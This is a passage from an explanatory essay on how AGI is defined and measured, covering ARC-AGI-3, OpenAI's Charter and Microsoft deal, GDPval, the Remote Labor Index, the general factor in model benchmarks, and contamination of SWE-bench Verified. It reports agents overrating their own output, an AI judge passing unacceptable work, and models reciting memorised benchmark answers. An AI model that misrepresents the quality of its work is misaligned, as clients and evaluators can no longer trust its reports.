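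Learning over long periods also requires memory between sessions. In ARC-AGI-3, a model keeps its notes during a game but starts the next one without them. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, analysts at the research firm Forrester who judged Astra an early form of AGI conceded that the learning they saw was limited to one session. Chollet's formula does not require memory between tasks, because he assumed for simplicity that a system starts each task with a blank state. He noted that one could extend it to a lifetime of learning. The foundation's definition of AGI needs that extension, since people acquire many skills by building on earlier ones.

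The results therefore meet the definition for short, closed games, if we set aside the question of prior knowledge. They don't yet show that a model can learn every skill a human can.

### ARC Prize's verdict and Chollet's forecast

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". When Astra saturated it, the organisation called it a step change but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

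This can look like moving the goalposts, because earlier in the year ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* said that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", and Astra then outlearned the median person on nearly every level. But the foundation had said from the start that it was measuring the remaining gap between people and machines, and that it would need new tests as the gap closed. Legg's search for gaps works the same way, so passing one test removes only one objection.

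ARC Prize's next test may measure something different from its earlier ones. Alberto says in *GPT-6 Astra* that ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027, and that ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Earlier versions were meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Most people find innovation hard, so a machine that failed at it might still learn as well as they do.

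In a February 2026 post quoted in a Hacker News thread, Chollet expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year" and warned that scores would rise fast if large laboratories targeted it. Astra saturated it about five months after the benchmark's launch. In September, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date.

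## AGI as doing most economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". This definition is based mainly on the economic value of a system's skills, which is not part of Chollet's definition. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the new charter that April and described building such systems as the company's mission from then on.

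The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To keep this commitment, OpenAI would need to know what counts as AGI, but every term in the definition is open to argument.

### What each term requires

A highly autonomous system does a job without someone directing each step. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, but the Charter includes it in the definition of AGI. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis might not count as highly autonomous, because Levent Alpöge steered the search. But human employees have managers too, and the Charter doesn't say how much direction is too much.

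"Outperform" could mean doing better work, doing it faster or doing it more cheaply. A program that translates slightly worse than a professional, but at a thousandth of the price, might take most of the market. It also matters whether the system has to beat a typical worker in each occupation or the best one.

"Most" means more than half, but the Charter doesn't specify whether to count tasks or jobs. Suppose every job consists of ten equally valuable tasks, and an AI does six of the ten better than people in every job. It outperforms people at 60% of tasks but at no whole job. Experts' forecasts also differ greatly depending on which is counted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites surveys in which the median date is 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Some of that gap must come from how the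 surveys asked the question, since machines that can do every task better should be able to do every job.

"Economically valuable work" includes nursing and roofing as well as programming, but probably not raising one's own children. Google DeepMind's definitions don't require a body, but under the Charter, a system that works only through a computer can be AGI only if most economically valuable work is done on computers. Creativity and reliable reasoning would help a language model plan a roof but wouldn't enable it to build one.

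Because OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems", a thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one occupation, would arguably satisfy it even though none of them would be general. OpenAI presumably didn't intend this.

### A target that moves

Work tends to get cheaper when machines take it over, and this changes what "most economically valuable work" refers to. Suppose people in an economy spend $60 of every $100 on office work and $40 on care. AI then takes over all the office work, and competition between AI companies cuts its price by 95%. The table shows what happens if people keep buying the same amounts of both, and if they instead spend their savings on more care.

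| | Before | Same purchases, new prices | Savings spent on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | $60 | $3 | $3 |
| Care | $40 | $40 | $97 |
| AI's share of spending | 0% | 7% | 3% |

The same AI work makes up 60% of the economy's work when valued at the old prices, but 3% to 7% at the new ones. The share at the new prices depends on how much more office work people buy when it gets cheaper. If they bought twenty times as much, AI would keep its 60% share.

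Two centuries ago, most people worked on the land. In rich countries, machines now do most of that work, and farming is only a small part of the economy. By the standards of 1800, machines have taken over most economically valuable work, but farm machines are not considered AGI.

Fixing the list of jobs and their prices at a certain date, say 2018, would make the definition testable but leave out any occupation invented since. Without a fixed date, an AI could outperform people at everything except care and still never do most of the economy's valuable work.

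Some of this is visible on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the average income from each fell 13%. Total spending on them therefore grew by about 65%, so work doesn't always lose its share when it gets cheaper. But income from basic AI work, where the freelancer mostly runs the tools, fell 28%. Entry-level projects of all kinds fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, though the whole market shrank 19.1%, so AI may not explain all of the entry-level decline.

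Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Automation seems to be lowering the value of some work while creating more of other work, and both effects change the total amount of economically valuable work against which the Charter's "most" is measured.

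### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, entitled Microsoft to a share of OpenAI's revenue and a licence to its technology. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, the licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

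The Charter's definition would have been hard to enforce in a contract, and the companies reportedly agreed on a financial one. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* recounts The Information's report that their 2023 contract tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. The companies have not published that contract, so the figure comes from press reports.

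Accountants can check a profit, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product that everybody needed, and a system that could do any job might earn its owner very little if competitors sold something just as good and drove the price down to the cost of running it.

The arrangement also gave the two companies opposite interests, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would stop if it declared AGI. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, but the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI to apply.

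Since OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement on April 27, 2026, OpenAI can say that it has reached AGI without changing what it owes Microsoft. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published, it will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone.

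OpenAI had begun to talk less about AGI overall. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published that year focus more on present concerns than the Charter did. The Charter and its definition of AGI are still on OpenAI's website.

### GDPval

A direct way to test the Charter's definition is to give models work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, named after gross domestic product. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience based the tasks on real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The model receives the files a worker would have and produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

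In GDPval, an expert in the field compares a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and prefers one or calls a tie. In the updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons. That would meet the OpenAI Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" if a tie were good enough and GDPval were a fair sample of all paid work. Epoch AI notes, however, that GDPval covers the highest-earning occupations in each industry that are mostly digital.

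The sample leaves out physical and lower-paid occupations, so it doesn't fairly represent economically valuable work. Each task also comes with a complete brief, but much of a consultant's job is finding out what the client wants.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal successor based on longer projects in fields such as consulting and finance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models tested in November 2026, 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra.

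Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the original test and scores it with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict who will win. It rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points lower than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means losing about 56% of direct comparisons with Sol. Yet Astra scored higher on the firm's overall index of intelligence, so it had improved at reasoning while getting worse at producing work that judges preferred. It may have stopped before the work was polished, since it took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's models.

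### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built a harder test. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median time to complete a project was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

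When the index launched in 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Less than eight months after the first results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so 15.8% probably understates what the best models can do now.

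Fable's result is still far below "most", and it makes models look less capable than GDPval does. GDPval's tasks end in documents and slides, which language models produce well. A freelance project may need a 3D model, a video with synchronised sound and several mutually consistent files. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone. Fable's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and no client would have accepted it as finished.

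Cost also matters in judging whether the AI outperforms people. The researchers allowed Fable up to $150 per project. If it had used the full budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, one and a half times the average freelancer's fee. The price of running models falls quickly, so this disadvantage may not last.

### What paid work needs

Reasoning and creativity both help with economically valuable work. GDPval found that models did better with more reasoning effort. The first successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in creative fields, such as sound effects, logos and advertisements, along with report writing and finding data.

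But the index is poor evidence for premise 2, which attributes models' failures mainly to unreliable reasoning. Models' success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, but it would have fallen if errors built up over a long chain of steps. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a fast-moving game, which a professional can do quickly. Transcribing music needs hearing and playtesting needs quick reactions, and Hendrycks and colleagues list both abilities separately from reasoning.

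Using software is another separate ability. It matters because most programs were made for people, and many can only be used through the screen. The benchmark OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer this way. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks, taking about 40 minutes on each, 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol.

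It matters for checking work too. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed only 6.3%. If it accepted everything that people accepted, only about a third of the projects it passed were good enough to sell, and it passed about 12% of the unacceptable work, roughly the false-pass rate estimated above for Aletheia's proof checker. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was a crude, misshapen block, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

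Pairing a generator with a checker is still worthwhile here. The researchers found that agents were too optimistic about their own output, so they added a second agent to criticise each draft as a demanding client would. This improved the results but didn't make them reliable, because the critic was no better at operating the software than the agent doing the work.

To test longer work, Artificial Analysis gives models simulated projects that would take several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons between them. Most of the gain came from better analysis, while its presentation got worse. Reliability remains a problem even in shorter assignments. On a test of financial analysis with real spreadsheets, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions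 correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An employer would want to know in advance which of the other answers to check.

Neither of the two main benchmarks tests how well models deal with people. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour, projects that require contact with the client, such as tutoring or customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. It covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A perfect score would therefore not show that a system outperforms people at most valuable work, but a low score is good evidence that it doesn't.

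### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He has described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

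Brockman gives his reasons in a Guardian report, reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. He says that models now solve century-old mathematical problems and that people can also use them to speed up the economy and in their own lives. His argument resembles the strong claim, since its evidence is success at very hard reasoning and usefulness across many fields. It differs from the Charter's test, because a system can be useful in every occupation without outperforming people in most of them.

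Brockman came closest to giving a threshold in an interview recorded before the launch (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). According to a Chinese summary (卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*), he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Under that standard, AGI is whatever most people agree to call AGI. A survey could test whether a model meets it, but the answer would change as people got used to better machines.

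OpenAI could have offered evidence under its own definition of AGI, but Tech Trenches points out that it left GDPval out of the announcement and Astra's technical report. OpenAI may have thought the test was out of date, since it later reported results on the new version. But Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval is one of the few tests on which Astra did worse than its predecessor.

Altman was less enthusiastic than his colleague. Days before the launch, he called AGI at best "a very poorly defined term" and said he had almost called it an irrelevant marketing term.

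A few days after the launch, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips that trained Astra and the 400,000 coming next, but did not define AGI. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second declaration of the year, and that the first cited the popularity of AI agents. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he called the term effectively meaningless between the two declarations. Nvidia profits from excitement about AI, which doesn't make Huang wrong, but his post gave readers no way to check the claim.

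### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, responded on September 10 with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades.

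The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test is close to the Charter's definition. It measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. It is easier to apply than the Charter's definition because it gives a percentage rather than a yes-or-no answer, and less demanding because machines don't have to outperform people. Other tests are less closely tied to paid work. In the coffee test, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

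The comparison finds evidence for Astra on several of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI reported lower scores on work that resembled a job, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional assignments with several steps. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities. The Society relied on results from earlier GPT models for the oldest proposal, Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

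The report also objects to crediting one system with another's achievements. A stronger internal model, not Astra, found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. That might not matter under the Charter's definition, which refers to "systems" in the plural, but it matters a great deal for the claim that Astra itself is AGI.

### One system, several verdicts

Even if the declarations had named a definition, people could have rejected it in favor of another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines one example, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess whether each family of definitions supports that claim.

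| What the definition counts | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Place in a scheme of capabilities | No |
| Profile of mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence of labour replacement |
| Nothing, because the term is too unclear | No verdict |

The claim sounds convincing partly because it uses the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues also compare machines with a well-educated adult, but they require an AI to match the adult across all ten abilities. The word "many" removes that condition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking of any such claim which people the machine beat, at which tasks, and with how much help and effort.

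The paper also asks who wrote a definition, who may revise it, who profits from the verdict and who certifies it. The Charter does badly on these questions because OpenAI wrote the definition, can change it and sells the systems in question, and its president said they qualified. The paper argues that a definition from an interested party is less suitable as a public standard, though not false for that reason.

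One person chose the paper's definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and nobody else has repeated the scoring yet. Some of its verdicts may also be out of date, particularly the one on learning new skills, because GPT-6 Astra later learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people.

The conclusion about labour is the one that applies to the Charter, and better evidence now supports it. The 15.8% automation rate on freelance projects, in a test that excludes physical work and contact with clients, counts strongly against the claim that Fable 5 outperformed people at most valuable work. The falling demand for freelance writing and translation is consistent with AI replacing some people. But some clients may have accepted a worse translation because it was free, in which case AI replaced the translator without outperforming her.

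## Whether general ability is one thing

People who think language models are one ingredient short of general intelligence assume that general intelligence is a single thing. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether this is true of people, and researchers have recently applied the psychologists' methods to language models.

### The general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than most people to be good at picturing a shape from another angle. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence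 of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that best summarises all the scores. The simplest way to find it is to look for the weighted average of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, this average captures a share of

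(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If twelve tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, their first principal component accounts for 54% of the variation in scores, compared with 8% if the tests were unrelated. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, report that *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

There is good evidence that *g* is not just a product of which tests psychologists chose. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites research in which separately designed sets of tests produced general factors that correlated at more than 0.95. People's *g* also predicts how far they go in education and how well they do their jobs.

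### A cause or only a summary

These findings leave open whether *g* causes test scores or only summarizes them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference by comparing thermometers with economic indexes. Readings from several thermometers rise and fall together because temperature causes them all. An economic index sums up many measurements in one number, but it doesn't cause any company to do well. Spearman thought *g* was a cause, like temperature, and called it mental energy.

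Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that test scores would rise together even without a general ability if the tests drew on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Suppose three abilities, A, B and C, are unrelated. One test depends equally on A and B, a second on B and C, and a third on A and C. Any two tests share one of their two abilities, so every correlation is 0.5, about the average correlation between people's test scores. The general factor captures 67% of the variation, yet no ability is common to all three tests. Conway and colleagues support a modern version, called process overlap theory, in which many tests draw on the same few processes for controlling attention.

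Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities help one another grow. A child's vocabulary, for instance, helps her learn ideas, which help her learn more words. If every ability helped every other equally, test scores would correlate exactly as they would if they had a single cause, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

Each explanation has critics. After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what *g* would physically be. Thomson's theory has trouble explaining why some very narrow tests are good indicators of *g*. Gilles Gignac argues that the growth theory predicts weaker correlations in small children, but that *g* is stable from the age of three. Van der Maas disputes his premise.

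Whether *g* is a cause or a summary affects what we can expect from adding reasoning to a language model. If *g* is a cause, raising it should improve a system at everything, but if it is a summary, adding an ability improves performance only on the tasks that use it.

In process overlap theory, strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. A system that reasons correctly about 99% of visual puzzles but perceives only 40% of them accurately will solve about 40%. The models that couldn't reliably perceive Raven's matrices had roughly this problem.

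### The general factor in language models

Researchers can repeat the analysis on models by treating each one as a person taking a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac used scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models listed there in March 2024 were close copies of one another, so they reduced the sample to 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine.

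The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics correlated most strongly with it, at 0.96. This seems to support the idea that reasoning is the key to general ability.

Improving a skill that indicates general ability doesn't necessarily improve general ability. Training a model on mathematics problems, for example, might raise its mathematics score without improving much else. In practice, reasoning has helped much more with Chollet's puzzles than with creativity.

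The choice of tests may have inflated the correlations. None of the tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and Ilić and Gignac thought their tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems were acceptable at best. People's scores on purely verbal tests also correlate with each other more strongly than their scores on mixed tests do, at 0.55 to 0.60, though that is still below the correlation for models.

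For this reason, Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" instead of AGI. They left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning the knowledge and skill a model absorbed in training. Gignac had argued elsewhere that there may be more evidence for achievement, and Krakauer interprets the study that way.

Even a strong general factor would reveal little about what language models lack, because the method detects only differences between the models tested. If none of them can remember yesterday's conversation, memory can't explain why one scores higher than another, so it won't appear as a factor however important it is. The 66% is therefore compatible with every model lacking the same several abilities.

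The number of factors also depends on the sample. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) applied the method to 29 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), that analysis found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper attributes this partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

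### Whether reasoning models split the factor

Krakauer examined how the general factor changed as new models appeared. He looked for the scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but found only 42% of them. His comparison over time therefore uses four benchmarks, which test general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

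| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The first component is the weighted average described above, and Krakauer treats it as the general factor. Its share fell to 64% when reasoning models such as o1 arrived. He thinks this was because a second component was emerging, which separated "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". Reasoning models did especially well on competition mathematics and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while models that relied on what they had learned in training did relatively well on the other benchmarks. If he is right, reasoning is partly a separate ability, which developers can improve without improving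 everything else.

The evidence for this split is thin. The last period has only four models, so three components can capture all the variation among them, and the first would capture at least a third of it even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that his statistical test for extra components can't be used on so few models and calls the result descriptive. By a common rule of thumb, a second component also appeared in the first period, which had three models, none of them reasoning models.

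Some of the decline came too early for reasoning models to have caused it, since the share had already fallen from 92% to 80% in models from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising, for example by training models further on code. Correlations can also weaken when the leading models approach full marks on a benchmark, because their scores then hardly differ.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks, the original four plus GPQA. Seven of the ten correlations between the resulting scores were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He concluded that gains in one ability came at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If a teacher subtracts a student's average mark from each of the student's marks, the student can be above average in French only by being below it in another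 subject. With five equally related tests, every correlation would be −0.25 after the subtraction, so an average of −0.24 is no evidence of a trade-off.

Competition mathematics and GPQA still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. However, Krakauer's test did not confirm a second component in any of the samples large enough for it.

The general factor may also be weaker than it appears. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together over the years. After Krakauer removed this trend from the scores of the 19 models tested on all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models also learn from much of the same text, and developers tune them for the same well-known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together without any shared ability, and Krakauer had no way to remove these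 effects.

Reasoning may therefore be a partly separate ability, though the evidence is weak and the largest recent sample points to a single factor. Neither result does much to support the strong claim. If models differ mainly in one general ability, a model that is strong at everything else should not be weak at reasoning. If reasoning is separate, developers can add it on its own, but the other missing abilities won't necessarily come with it. The strong claim requires that a model could lack only reasoning, and that adding it would be enough for general intelligence. That is possible, as a car may lack only its engine, but correlations between benchmarks provide no evidence for it.

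### Whether any intelligence is general

Some researchers think the idea of general intelligence is mistaken. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a dispute that began on a podcast in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said, people play chess badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

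Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He called a system general if it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought that brains and large AI models roughly met this standard. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

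LeCun and his co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems and don't notice their blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are worse.

Hassabis's definition is too easy to meet, because even an old home computer running a very slow learning program could learn anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory. People stand out for how much they learn with limited time and memory. But LeCun's side is also wrong to count all possible problems, because most of them have no pattern to learn, and failing at those is hardly a limitation. People can learn an enormous range of useful things, though not everything.

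Hassabis and LeCun disagreed more about terminology than about the machines. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, while LeCun said language models would never reach humanlike intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems outperform general ones when resources are limited, so they expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse at each than a specialist. Developments in 2026 suggest that this is only partly right. AlphaProof Nexus still solved its nine Erdős problems with only a general-purpose language model and Lean, though the hardest ones cost more.

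Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches a similar conclusion by studying children. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different abilities are in tension. Young children learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of one of her talks describes childhood as a time for exploring, adulthood for using that learning to get things done, and old age for caring for others and passing on knowledge.

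In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Gopnik compares the first two stages to simulated annealing, a method from computer science in which a program begins by jumping wildly between possible solutions, then gradually settles into small improvements. She thinks IQ tests mostly measure how well people do at school, and that doing well at school can conflict with exploring. Her interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objects that open-minded people tend to have higher IQs. The positive correlations between tests are also evidence against strong trade-offs, although they come mainly from the school-like tests she has in mind.

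Gopnik's argument applies directly to premise 4, because having many unusual ideas is a form of exploring, while reasoning correctly through a long argument is closer to using what one already knows. Hassabis's difficulty in making Sparrow more accurate without making it less creative may be an example of the tension between the two. But Gopnik also says that good scientists go back and forth between them, and simulated annealing does one after the other. A system that generates ideas freely and then checks them strictly can do the same, so the tension doesn't rule out combining the two abilities.

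### What remains of the claim

If LeCun and Gopnik are right, the strong claim is false, but only because nothing, including people, is generally intelligent. Supporters of the claim can avoid this objection by using a definition like Shane Legg's, which is based on the range of mental tasks people typically do, not on a single underlying ability. The strong claim then becomes that a creative model that reasons reliably could do nearly all of those tasks, or learn to. This has to be tested task by task, and such a model may be able to prove theorems but not remember an office's preferences for its reports.

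The weak claim has a different problem. If there are several separate abilities, "toward AGI" has no fixed direction until someone decides how much each ability counts. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasoning ten points out of 100, while a definition based on paid work would weight reasoning by how much that work depends on it. When extra deliberation improves a model's arithmetic but worsens its common sense, whether the model has moved toward AGI depends on the weights.

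Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to beat people at anything people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns, which is close to Chollet's approach, but they wouldn't treat human performance as the standard. The question about language models would then be whether creativity and reliable reasoning are enough for fast learning. GPT-6 Astra's results on short games are encouraging. However, Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks are useful enough to count, so someone would have to choose the tasks for their measure too.

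## What beating people on benchmarks shows

People who think AI has reached general intelligence usually point to its benchmark scores. The argument from a score to general intelligence makes four claims, each stronger than the last:

1. A model scored higher than people on a benchmark.
2. It is better than people at that kind of task.
3. It is better than people across the whole field, such as programming or law.
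4. It has general ability.

Suppose each claim, if true, made the next one 80% likely. The high score would then make general ability only about 51% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though every step was probably right.

### Training on the test

Language models learn from much of the public internet, including many benchmarks and their answers. If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, the model's score may reflect memory instead of skill.

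It ruined SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI programming for about a year and a half. The test's 500 problems come from 12 open-source software projects. The model reads a report of a bug or a missing feature, along with the code as it stood before a person fixed it, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and doesn't break anything else.

OpenAI chose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on them and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), advised other developers to do the same. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, a fix had to add a setting called "edit_only", which the problem never explicitly asked for. In its written reasoning,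 GPT-5.2 recalled that this setting was introduced around version 4.1 of the software.

On a test of 500 problems, 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best score had risen by slightly less than that in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the problems, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could recite some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced an exact fix when given only the problem's ID. A model that can recite an answer may still have solved the problem without relying on memory, but OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen in training.

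This doesn't mean the models can't program. METR's time horizons, which come from different tasks, rose quickly over the same period. But SWE-bench Verified could no longer show how much of a model's score came from skill.

### Tests that measure something else

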